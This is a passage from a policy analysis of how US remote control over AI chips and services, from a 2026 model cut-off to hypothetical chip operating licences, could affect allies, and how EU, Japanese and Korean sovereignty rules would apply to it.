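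Allies also talked more about building their own AI. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, calling the cut-off "another wake-up call". Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks appeared in 2013, thinks both episodes branded allies as adversaries and sent them looking for alternatives. But he also counts some 135 state-funded AI projects in 46 countries as of 2026, and many of those must have begun before June, as Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund did.

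France's domestic intelligence agency announced the same month that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* treats these decisions as signs that Europe is moving towards using its own systems for national-security data and American ones for most commercial work. Both decisions may have had nothing to do with Anthropic. Euronews (2026) described European governments as far from united on how much to spend to reduce their dependence, and the EU's legislative response was already under way.

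The Fable 5 cut-off only partly resembles disabling an installed chip. Anthropic controlled the servers that ran the model, so the company could stop serving it in an evening. An H100 in a French data centre would have kept working despite the same order, unless it needed an operating licence.

A cut-off through chip licences would be worse in one respect, because it could target a single country. The issuer could refuse operating licences to that country's machines while every American data centre carried on as usual. The June order shut out American customers along with everyone else, and more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against it. The disruption and opposition may have hastened the reversal, though officials did not say so. The American customers who complained loudest in June would have no reason to object to a cut-off that spared them. The government made a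 similar distinction when it restored Mythos 5. Once it had a list of acceptable users, it restored Americans' access and left foreigners waiting.

Still, the order was not an attempt to coerce anyone abroad. While it was in force, the administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the government wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and the model to return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). The episode is strong evidence that US cut-offs can hurt allies even when they are not the target. The cases from 2025 are better evidence of deliberate pressure.

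### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

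Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services, but said it had stayed in touch with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court itself. It is still disputed how far the decision was Microsoft's own. The sanctions had no end date. In the autumn the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

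Email on an American company's servers, like Fable 5, is a poor analogy for an installed chip, but the precision of the cut-off is relevant to chips. Removing one man's mailbox was a matter of compliance, whereas cutting off the whole court, whose 125 member states include nearly all of America's European allies, would have been a major diplomatic act. The Netherlands, which hosts and supports the court, had no say.

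The sanctions order banned services in general without mentioning email, and a company's lawyers interpreted the ban as covering it. If renewing a chip's operating licence also counted as a service, a sanctioned university or shipping company would lose the use of its accelerators in the same way, even if the drafters had not considered chips.

### Fighter jets that need their maker

The F-35 is the case most like an AI accelerator, because it is an expensive American machine that allies own and keep at home, with closed software they mostly can't change. Several European air forces fly it. In March 2025, as relations with Washington worsened, European politicians and journalists began to ask whether the United States could switch it off remotely.

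The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the jet has no kill switch, and nobody has produced evidence of one. But the jet depends on continuing American support. Its computers need mission data files to help them recognise enemy radars and missiles, and most foreign operators rely on facilities in the United States to produce those files. It also needs spare parts from a shared international pool and a logistics system that the American manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, runs. A country that lost all three could still fly its jets the next day, but within months it would have fewer flyable aircraft, and those would be less likely to survive against modern air defences.

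No ally has had its F-35s cut off once they were in service. The closest precedent is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, but the United States refused to deliver its aircraft, after a long period of warnings and for a publicly stated reason.

CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland as allies that walked back or reconsidered F-35 purchases, partly because of US control through embedded software, and uses them as a warning about governance features in chips. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed. Portugal's defence minister spoke openly about the predictability of allies, but in Switzerland the main dispute was over price. In Denmark, the chairman of parliament's defence committee said publicly that he regretted helping to choose the F-35, but seven months later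 the government ordered 16 more. Fear of a cut-off seems to change close decisions where a good alternative exists. Buyers of AI accelerators have weaker alternatives than buyers of fighter jets, who can choose the Eurofighter.

Israel is the one F-35 operator with a better arrangement, having negotiated the right to install its own systems on its jets and do much of its own maintenance. For an equivalent arrangement, an accelerator buyer would need the right to sign firmware, which Nvidia gives to no one.

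### Six days without intelligence

On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine argued in front of cameras in the Oval Office. Within days, Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence-sharing. The American company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government satellite imagery service.

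The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, left little doubt about the purpose of the pause when he compared it to hitting a mule with a plank to get the animal's attention.

The United States cut off information to Ukraine, which is a partner but not a treaty ally. American rocket launchers already in Ukraine still fired, but their crews had less help finding distant targets. If the launchers had contained operating licences, Washington could have disabled them too.

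The pause is nonetheless the best support for the claim that governments are tempted to use a power that is quick and reversible. It did the United States almost no harm, took effect in a day, put pressure on one government, and ended as soon as that government gave way. European states responded by supplying more of their own intelligence. In January 2026 Macron claimed that France was providing two-thirds of the intelligence Ukraine received, though that figure is hard to check. Ukraine had also been in a full-scale war for three years when the pause began, which gave European states more reason to act than a dispute about data centres would.

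### Whether a kill switch would add much

The main reply to these objections is that Washington can already hurt an ally's computing by blocking new chips, stopping repairs and withholding updates. On this argument, an American president who wanted to punish South Korea would hardly need a kill switch.

The reply is right about the long run, because accelerators age quickly and a country that received no new ones for five years would fall far behind. It is much less convincing about the first months. The South Korean company with 10,000 accelerators on 30-day licences would lose them all within a month if the issuer stopped renewing. A ban on repairs would work far more slowly. Even on the pessimistic assumption that 10% of the chips failed each year in ways only Nvidia can repair, the company would lose about 80 in the first month and still have about 5,900 (10,000 × 0.9⁵) after five years.

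| What Washington could do | How soon users abroad would feel it | How soon service could return | How narrowly it could aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sales of new chips | Months to years | Weeks to months, while deliveries restart | One buyer or a whole country |
| Stop repairs and spare parts | Gradually, over years | Weeks | One buyer |
| Withhold firmware and drivers | Usually months, sooner if someone finds a serious flaw | Hours to days | One buyer, if no one else passes the files on |
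| Cut off an American cloud service or AI model | Hours | Hours to days | One account |
| Refuse 30-day operating licences | From the first day, with every chip stopped in a month | Hours to days | One chip |

The time matters because in six months an ally can negotiate, move its most important work to the chips it has left, rent capacity elsewhere, or wait for American companies to complain about lost sales. Blocking new chips also reduces Nvidia's sales from the first quarter, while disabling chips already sold might not reduce them until foreign customers begin to cancel orders.

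An operating licence in the chip would do the most harm to allies that have spent money to depend less on the United States. A ministry that rents its accelerators from Microsoft or Amazon can already be cut off within hours, so the licence would add very little to its exposure. A ministry that bought its own accelerators to escape this exposure would lose most of the protection it paid for, as would an air-gapped military site, which no American cloud company can shut down today.

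The value of reversibility is harder to judge. A company training a model can save its progress and lose only the week its chips are disabled. But if a hospital uses accelerators to read scans, restoring the licences on Monday doesn't undo any harm from scans delayed over the weekend. Officials may also find it easier to order a cut-off when they know the damage is temporary, as the Ukraine pause suggests.

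Allies object to Washington having sole control over disablement, which also has uses they might welcome. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol in occupied Ukraine, and someone remotely locked the machines after they reached Chechnya. A Dutch company would want to be able to do the same to stolen accelerators. Chatham House, which criticises the June order as volatile and protectionist, still lists "kill switches" for AI models among the measures that international governance may need.

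### Promises not to use it

A company's promise is the easiest assurance to get. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and offered to put this in its contracts with European governments. That has some value because a lawsuit creates delay and publicity. But a company can't promise to keep a service running while it contests a binding order. Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake and said so the same day, but still complied within hours.

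Presidential promises are not much stronger. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order on AI at the beginning of June 2026 that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later. A lawyer can distinguish an export licence from a licence to release a model, but a foreign customer who had taken the order as reassurance still lost access.

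A statutory ban would be better, provided it forbade companies to put remote disablement into exported chips and stopped Commerce from using any other law to demand it. The second condition is essential because the June order rested on powers that nobody had thought applied to a chatbot. The Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause falls short of such a ban. CSIS described the bill more generously, as prohibiting features that disable a chip "without due process", but even on that reading Washington could disable a chip after giving its owner a hearing.

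Congress could repeal such a ban, perhaps in a few lines of an annual defence bill. The president could not repeal it alone, though he might claim that emergency powers override it. The ban would protect allies best if it kept kill switches out of the chips altogether, because a repeal would then change nothing in Germany until German owners installed new firmware, which they could refuse to do. If the ban only forbade using kill switches already in the chips, they could be used as soon as it was repealed. Allies should therefore care more about whether Congress bans building kill switches than about whether it bans using them.

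Notice and a right of appeal would address a different fault of the June order, which came without warning, took effect at once and gave no specific reasons. Commerce did not publish the order, and according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department does not normally publish letters of this kind. Congress could require 90 days' notice, written reasons and an independent hearing before anyone refused to renew a licence. But the 2018 export-control statute currently exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies. Any notice rule would also very likely have an exception for emergencies, and officials would decide what counted as an emergency.

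Long licences could give allies a notice period that nobody can waive. If the South Korean company's 10,000 chips held one-year licences with evenly spread expiry dates, a refusal to renew would stop about 820 of them in the first 30 days, instead of all of them, and half would still be running after six months. But a smuggled chip could also run for up to a year, so enforcement officials would want shorter licences than allies would. Washington could offer long licences only to countries where smuggling is rare.

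A treaty promise would be the hardest to obtain, since it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but it is easier to leave than it looks. President Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each time on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. It could protect a chip treaty in the same way, although no court has tested such a law.

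An agreement's exceptions might matter more than its withdrawal terms. Trade agreements usually let a government set aside its obligations for national security, which was the reason given in June 2026. An ally's negotiators would have to get that exception removed for chips already delivered, or at least narrowed to war and proven diversion. They could also ask that the issuer provide a full year of licences on the day either side gives notice to withdraw.

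## European digital-sovereignty rules applied to accelerators

Allies can set rules for what their own public bodies buy without waiting for US promises, and the EU has gone further with this than most. The European Commission wrote its rules for cloud services, but some of the criteria mention firmware, accelerators, telemetry and foreign orders to suspend a service. They give a fairly good idea of how European officials would judge an accelerator that reports to a US-run server. Applying them to a chip is still an inference, and no EU body is known to have done it.

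### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out how to compare companies that bid to supply cloud services to EU institutions. The Commission used it to award a €180 million contract in April 2026, according to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). IAPP's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools* lists the winners as Post Telecom, STACKIT, Scaleway and Proximus. Other public bodies may copy the method but don't have to.

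Evaluators judge each bid against eight objectives. The right-hand column gives the criterion under each that matters most for accelerators.

| Objective | Weight | Relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Whether the service can continue despite a request to suspend it, or without the vendor's support |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws with cross-border reach, such as the US CLOUD Act |
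| Data and AI | 10% | Whether storage and processing stay in Europe |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can maintain the technology without a foreign vendor |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware comes from, and which country's law governs its firmware |
| Technology | 15% | European independence in processors and accelerators |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Whether EU operators can develop and apply security patches themselves |
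| Environmental sustainability | 5% | None that concerns foreign control |

Each bid gets an assurance level, called a SEAL, and a score. SEAL-0 means exclusive control from outside the EU, and SEAL-4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. A bid's overall SEAL is the lowest it achieves on any objective. The buyer rejects bids below a minimum, which was SEAL-2 in the April tender, and uses the score to help rank the rest:

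Score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Suppose a bidder with American accelerators earns full marks on six objectives, 30% on supply chain and 40% on technology. Its score is 65 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 77. If evaluators also halve its marks for data and AI because the accelerators send telemetry to the United States, the score falls to 72.

The possible effect on the SEAL matters much more than the loss of five points. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* requires full control of data, including its location, for SEAL-2. If evaluators count telemetry as data, the bid could fall to SEAL-1 on that one objective, and the buyer would reject it whatever its score.

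The guidance also requires a SEAL-2 service to keep running if it loses access to its underlying technology, though it may lose updates and security patches. An H100 fits this description fairly well because it keeps working without Nvidia. An accelerator that needed a new operating licence every 30 days would not meet the requirement.

SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity and no exposure of member states to export-control measures. American accelerators remain subject to US re-export rules wherever they are, so a strict evaluator could not give SEAL-3 to a service that uses them. Yet most winners of the April tender reached SEAL-3, according to BlackBerry's *Sovereignty Effective Assurance Levels explainer*, a vendor blog post. If that is right, either the winning services don't depend on such chips or the evaluators were lenient. Scaleway rents out Nvidia accelerators, though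 the EU contract may not include any.

In its guidance, the Commission calls SEAL-4 "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign supply chains for chips and other hardware, and suggests relaxing the level for now.

### The June 2026 package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government's order to Anthropic, the European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. WiredGov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a revised Chips Act, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in energy.

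The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) begins by noting that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70%. The Commission lists the risks of such dependence, including remote access and control, sabotage, embargoes and sanctions, and its argument does not require evidence that a provider has done any of these things.

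The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Public bodies across the EU would have to buy at least level 1, for which providers assess themselves. Member states would decide which activities need levels 2 to 4, and independent auditors would check those services. Level 3 would exclude foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission recognises their home country's safeguards, and level 4 would exclude them even with that recognition. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts the top level at about 1% of public procurement.

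Großwald also describes that level as requiring EU-made hardware, but the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) expressly exclude hardware and cover only software. They define both terms as in an earlier EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, where software is the part of an electronic system that consists of computer code. On that definition, the proposal covers an accelerator's firmware but not its circuits. The audit instructions support this reading, since they include examining how a provider handles firmware changes.

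The revised Chips Act is mainly industrial policy. The Commission says it would promote investment in advanced semiconductors, strengthen supply chains and connect chipmakers with European customers. The original 2023 Act aimed to give the EU 20% of world chip production by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission expected the share to reach only 11.7%.

Neither proposal is likely to become law soon. The cloud proposal follows the ordinary legislative procedure, which gives Parliament and the Council of national ministers equal say, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Chips Act revision also needs approval from both. Agreement commonly takes well over a year, so the criteria could still change a great deal.

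### A public data centre with American accelerators

Suppose a Portuguese region owns a data centre with 2,000 Nvidia accelerators. A Portuguese company runs it with EU staff and sells cloud computing to hospitals and tax offices. A monitoring agent like Fleet Intelligence's sends readings from every server to a service that Nvidia runs in the United States.

Nvidia's new requirement would apply to this data centre only if Nvidia considered the operator a neocloud, perhaps because the operator also rents spare capacity to businesses. The assurance levels would apply because public bodies buy the service. Probably neither would apply to a ministry that ran its own machines for its own use.

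| Criterion | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU operator, staff and buildings | Proposed Act, level 2 | Meets |
| Customer alone controls access to encrypted data | Framework | Can meet |
| Service survives the loss of vendor support | Framework, SEAL-2 | Meets now, but would fail with operating licences |
| Customer telemetry stays in the EU | Proposed Act, level 1 | Fails, unless the public body asks for an exception |
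| Auditors can read security-relevant source code | Proposed Act, level 2 | Fails while Nvidia's firmware stays closed |
| No foreign control over the development of software | Proposed Act, level 4 | Fails if firmware counts as software |
| Origin of the chip itself | Framework | Loses marks |
| Origin of the chip itself | Proposed Act | Silent when setting assurance levels |

Level 1 is the lowest level, but Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) calls it "already substantial", and the treatment of telemetry illustrates why. Under the Commission's annexes, customer data includes telemetry and can include anything that results from a customer's use of the service. Data on how busy a hospital's accelerators are would very probably qualify, but a bare location ping probably wouldn't, because it measures the chip's distance from a landmark server, which doesn't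 depend on what the customer does.

Nvidia could meet the level 1 rule by keeping the readings on a server in Frankfurt. The readings would still be within reach of US law, as the Commission argues in its proposal about local versions of foreign cloud services. Level 2 also bars foreign companies from using data from the service to train or fine-tune an AI system. Nvidia wants to use customers' fault data to predict failures, so it might have to leave out this data centre's readings.

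Continuous monitoring could also change Nvidia's legal position. The Commission's guidance distinguishes suppliers, which deliver hardware and have no unsupervised access to it, from subcontractors, which help provide the service and, under the proposed Act, have a direct contract with the provider. A company that only sells chips is clearly a supplier. If auditors decided that running the monitoring service made Nvidia a subcontractor, level 2 would require Nvidia to use an EU-based company and EU infrastructure, and level 3 would exclude it unless US safeguards were recognized.

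The draft does not clearly cover operating licences for chips. From level 2, providers must block "remote features" in foreign software that could seriously disrupt a device. This plainly covers a shut-off command, but an expired licence stops a chip without any command that the operator could block. Another clause requires providers to prevent foreign disruption of the service, but at level 2 it applies only if the provider or a subcontractor is under foreign control. An auditor could still treat the licence as a remote feature. Parliament could remove the doubt by extending the rule to any function that needs periodic permission from outside the EU.

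The operator must also have a plan for moving to other software if the vendor fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. This is possible for most office software, but no replacement for Nvidia's firmware would run on its chips, so the plan would have to involve different chips. The audit instructions allow a fallback with "minimal viable functionality", which might mean running the hospital's most important models slowly on ordinary processors.

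The EU's Data Act already offers some protection. Since September 2025, it has required providers of data-processing services to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. This could cover chip telemetry, most of which is not personal. But it wouldn't help the Portuguese data centre as long as the readings go straight to the United States.

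### The comparison with Huawei

The EU has already judged a foreign supplier without proof of a backdoor. In January 2020, member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of measures for mobile networks. It recommends that governments assess each supplier's risk and keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of a network.

The assessment considers how likely a foreign government is to interfere with the supplier, based on factors such as the supplier's ownership, its links with that government, the country's laws and the government's ability to apply pressure. In June 2023 the Commission concluded that China's Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. It published no evidence of a backdoor, because the assessment doesn't require any.

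Nvidia would do badly on part of this test. US law can compel companies to disclose data, and the Commerce Department can use a private letter to restrict what they supply, as it did with Anthropic in June. Washington has also negotiated a share of Nvidia's revenue from some sales to China, an unusually close financial link. A European official who excluded Huawei because of what Beijing could order it to do would struggle to justify ignoring Washington's power over Nvidia.

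But the test also considers whether the foreign country has democratic checks and whether it has security or data-protection agreements with the EU. The United States has independent courts, in which an Anthropic customer challenged the June order, and a data-transfer agreement with the EU. It is also a NATO ally of 23 of the 27 member states. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and nobody expects a Chinese court to stop that. The proposed cloud Act would also treat the two countries differently, because it excludes foreign-controlled providers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, while the United States has no general equivalent.

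European telecoms companies could replace Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, although at considerable cost. But a data centre that excluded Nvidia would mostly have to turn to AMD or Google, which are also American.

In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as high-risk but allowed it to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive part of each 5G network. That May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre decided that it could no longer vouch for the products Huawei would have to make instead, and in July the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Huawei's conduct had not changed much in those six months. It became unacceptable as a supplier because a foreign government could cut off something it needed, and an accelerator that needs an operating licence would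 have the same weakness.

Applying the toolbox to Nvidia makes sense if it can lead to measures milder than exclusion. Governments could keep buying its accelerators while banning operating licences and outside telemetry at their most sensitive sites. The case for exclusion would become much stronger if the US government gained a technical means of stopping the chips, because the risk of foreign pressure that the toolbox covers would then apply directly to every machine.

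A binding version of the toolbox may follow. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act so that the EU could identify countries of concern and restrict their suppliers in critical sectors. Unlike the cloud proposal, the revision covers hardware, so it could apply to a chip's circuits as well as its firmware. However, the EU is very unlikely to designate the United States a country of concern.

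### Differences among European governments

EU member states would find it harder to agree on how to treat an American supplier than on Huawei, and they didn't act together even on Huawei. The EU's 5G security toolbox is voluntary, and by June 2023 only ten member states had used it to restrict high-risk suppliers. Sweden banned Huawei from 5G in 2020, while Germany agreed with its operators only in 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026. Spain was still storing police wiretaps on Huawei equipment in 2025.

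France has the strictest approach. Its SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive cloud services limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% of the provider, and all non-European shareholders together to 39%. France wanted similar protection against foreign law in the EU-wide cloud certificate that the EU began developing in 2019. A Dutch-led group that included Ireland, Poland and Sweden resisted, partly because it feared losing access to American services. The EU has still not adopted the certificate.

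The Dutch parliament voted in March 2025 for less dependence on American cloud companies. Germany's position is less clear. In 2025 the Bundeswehr's IT company bought a Google cloud system to run on its own premises without an outside connection. According to Großwald, the Bundeswehr decided in April 2026 against using Palantir for a military cloud and AI project and was examining European alternatives. The Google purchase suggests that Germany will accept American technology even for military work if the system doesn't have to communicate with its maker. Mandatory telemetry or expiring licences in accelerators would undermine that compromise.

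Poland and the Baltic states rely heavily on American troops to deter Russia, so they may object less in public than France does, regardless of their engineers' views.

The United Kingdom is outside these EU rules and closer to Washington. It was the first country to conclude a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and when the two governments signed a technology partnership in September 2025, Nvidia announced plans for 120,000 accelerators in Britain. But British cloud companies would count as foreign under the EU proposal and would need Commission recognition to reach level 3. Their chances look better than American companies' because the EU's decision accepting British data protection applies broadly, while its decision on the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme.

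### Cost and the lack of a European accelerator

Strict rules could exclude the US accelerators that Europe relies on. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful computer, opened in Germany in September 2025 and contains about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. The EU also wants "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and no European company could supply those chips.

Europe has its own chip designers. The French company SiPearl has developed Rhea1, a general-purpose processor for supercomputers. Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France design accelerators for running AI models, which is easier than competing with Nvidia on chips for training them. Axelera and Spain's Openchip belong to DARE, an EU-backed project with a first-phase budget of €240 million, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business made in revenue every six hours in its latest quarter.

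Most of these designs would still need a foreign factory. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden, but its most advanced process is 12 nanometres, several generations behind the one TSMC uses for the H100. But a European accelerator made in Taiwan could run firmware signed in Paris or Eindhoven, and Nvidia would have no part in its licences. American export rules might still apply to the chip if its design or manufacture used enough American technology.

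The cloud proposal would do little to help a European accelerator win customers. It suggests giving European added value at most 15 of 120 points in a tender, and European hardware is one of four factors in that score. If buyers split the 15 points equally among the four, a bid with European accelerators would gain 3.75 points, or about 3% of the total. That wouldn't compensate for a chip that did half as much work per euro, and the Commission says European added value should not decide the contract.

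Stricter preferences for European chips would raise buyers' costs. If a university hospital needed €10 million of Nvidia accelerators and the European alternative did half as much work per euro, the same capacity would cost €20 million, not counting any extra electricity or the cost of rewriting software. The hospital might reasonably accept a small risk of an American cut-off to save that money, while a defence ministry buying a few hundred chips might pay more to avoid the risk.

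Different national rules would add to the cost. The proposal is meant to reduce fragmentation, but each member state would do its own risk assessment. Denmark could put its hospital records at level 2 while France required level 3, where all staff providing the service must be EU citizens. A small provider would then need two versions of its service. The Commission acknowledges that different national approaches could undermine the scheme and plans to issue guidance.

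There is also disagreement about what the rules are for. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* reports that the cloud proposal uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times without a definition. The annexes do provide detailed tests, which weakens the complaint. But when none of the tests mentions a new chip feature, the lack of a definition makes it harder to decide whether the feature violates the law's purpose.

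### Trusted partners and tracked chips

On 10 November 2026, Money.pl's *Bruksela reaguje na skandal wokół szefa Nvidii* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the EU should cooperate on AI technologies only with very trusted partners. Her remark could apply to Nvidia, and the article presented it as Brussels' reaction to the controversy over the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. President Trump had just said that the FBI was looking into Huang, according to EUalive's *Trump says FBI probing Nvidia CEO Huang as China controversy deepens*.

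The remark is ambiguous because a partner could lose Europe's trust either by letting technology leak to China or by giving Washington too much control. Closer tracking of chips would ease the worry about leaks but worsen the one about control, so the remark is weak evidence of opposition to chip governance features.

In June, after the order to Anthropic, EU officials had focused on whether Washington trusted Europe. Neither Virkkunen nor Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted to stop buying American AI. Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Von der Leyen told the G7 that Europe and the US "use each other's trusted technology", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

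Two disputes in November bore more directly on who sets the rules. Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic-security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. On 30 November, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič defended the EU's own export controls against an American bill that could restrict the Dutch company ASML. He called the controls effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His remarks put on record an objection to Washington imposing its China policy on Europe. A government that believes its own controls work also has less reason to accept American tracking inside its data centres, though Šefčovič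 was talking about chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement the same day. Soon afterward, *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026), in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, opened by observing that Nvidia's control of its chips would no longer stop at the border.

The European companies most directly affected have reasons to keep any complaints private. Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London both rent out large numbers of Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia has invested in both companies, and both depend on it for their next deliveries.

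European neoclouds' public customers could object more easily. If the EU's proposed cloud act passes with its present telemetry rule, a European neocloud seeking government work would have to keep customers' telemetry in the EU, while Nvidia required it to use a service that may send that data outside the EU. Nvidia could offer European storage or accept a version of the agent that sent only a chip's identity and location. Otherwise each public body would have to ask explicitly for its data to leave the EU, and a minister might have to defend that request in parliament.

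## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as buyers and makers of AI chips

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan contribute more to making American AI accelerators than Europe does, but have said much less about who controls the chips after they are sold. None of the three governments appears to have publicly opposed location verification, telemetry or disablement in AI chips. Their own laws and their past disputes with Washington over factories, fighter aircraft and cloud services are the best guides to what they might say.

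### Japan

Japan's public AI research computer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, and the telecoms company SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. Fugaku, the country's flagship supercomputer, runs entirely on processors that Fujitsu designed, but its successor, due around 2030, will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia accelerators. A machine meant for drug research and disaster forecasting will then depend on firmware that only an American company can sign.

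Japan's main law against foreign dependence has so far helped Nvidia's sales. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government subsidise supplies of goods it designates as critical, including cloud services. In April 2024 the economy ministry promised five companies up to 72.5 billion yen (about $470 million at the time) for AI computing, most of it for Sakura Internet, a cloud company in Osaka. The subsidies make Japan less reliant on Amazon and Microsoft, but much of the money buys Nvidia accelerators. Sakura rents out its accelerators, so Nvidia might class it as a non-US neocloud and make it install Fleet Intelligence.

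Another part of the Act could apply to governance features directly. Since May 2024, large operators in sectors such as electricity, railways and finance have had to notify the government before they install designated equipment or let another company maintain it. Officials check whether someone outside Japan could use the equipment or the maintenance contract to disrupt the service. They normally have 30 days to do this but can extend the review to four months, and they can order changes.

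The law names no country and does not exempt the United States. If a power company's control room relied on accelerators that needed a monthly licence from an American server, a refusal to renew would seem to fit the law's description of disruption from outside, though no such case has arisen. Few operators run a grid or a railway on AI chips today, and the rule covers only designated equipment, so most accelerators in Japan probably fall outside it.

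The rules for Government Cloud, the shared service for ministries and local authorities, are easier on American companies. Providers must store the data in Japan but need not be Japanese. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all qualified, and Sakura, the only Japanese company, was selected in 2023 before its service met all the technical requirements. Japan has no equivalent of the EU's proposed level 3, which would exclude most foreign-controlled providers. A ministry that lets Amazon run its systems would seem inconsistent if it objected because the chips in those systems reported their location.

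Japanese officials have been firmer about fighter aircraft. When Japan and the United States developed the F-2 from the American F-16 in the late 1980s, the United States withheld the source code for the flight controls, and Japan had to write its own. For its next fighter, Japan's defence ministry insisted on the freedom to modify the aircraft, including its software, and in 2022 Japan chose to build it with Britain and Italy. Japan still accepts closed American software when it needs aircraft soon, and it plans to own 147 F-35s. But a manufacturer's promise of good behaviour would not meet its requirement for the new fighter. For an AI chip, the same requirement would mean a right to sign firmware.

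Japan also wants to make advanced chips again. Rapidus, a company that the government and large Japanese firms set up in 2022, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027. The government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to it by 2025. Rapidus will manufacture other companies' designs. If it made accelerators for Nvidia, it would have no more control over the firmware than TSMC has. Making a Japanese design would do more for Japan's independence. In January 2025 Rapidus agreed to work on domestic AI computing with Sakura and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that designs its own accelerators. A Japanese-designed chip could have Japanese signing keys from the start, though American export rules might still apply because Rapidus is using process technology from IBM.

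### South Korea

In October 2025, during a summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 accelerators, about four times as many as the country then had. Naver, which runs the largest Korean search engine, was to get 60,000, and the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai about 50,000 each. An NHN Cloud data centre in Seoul already runs 7,656 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to *엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다* (한, 2026).

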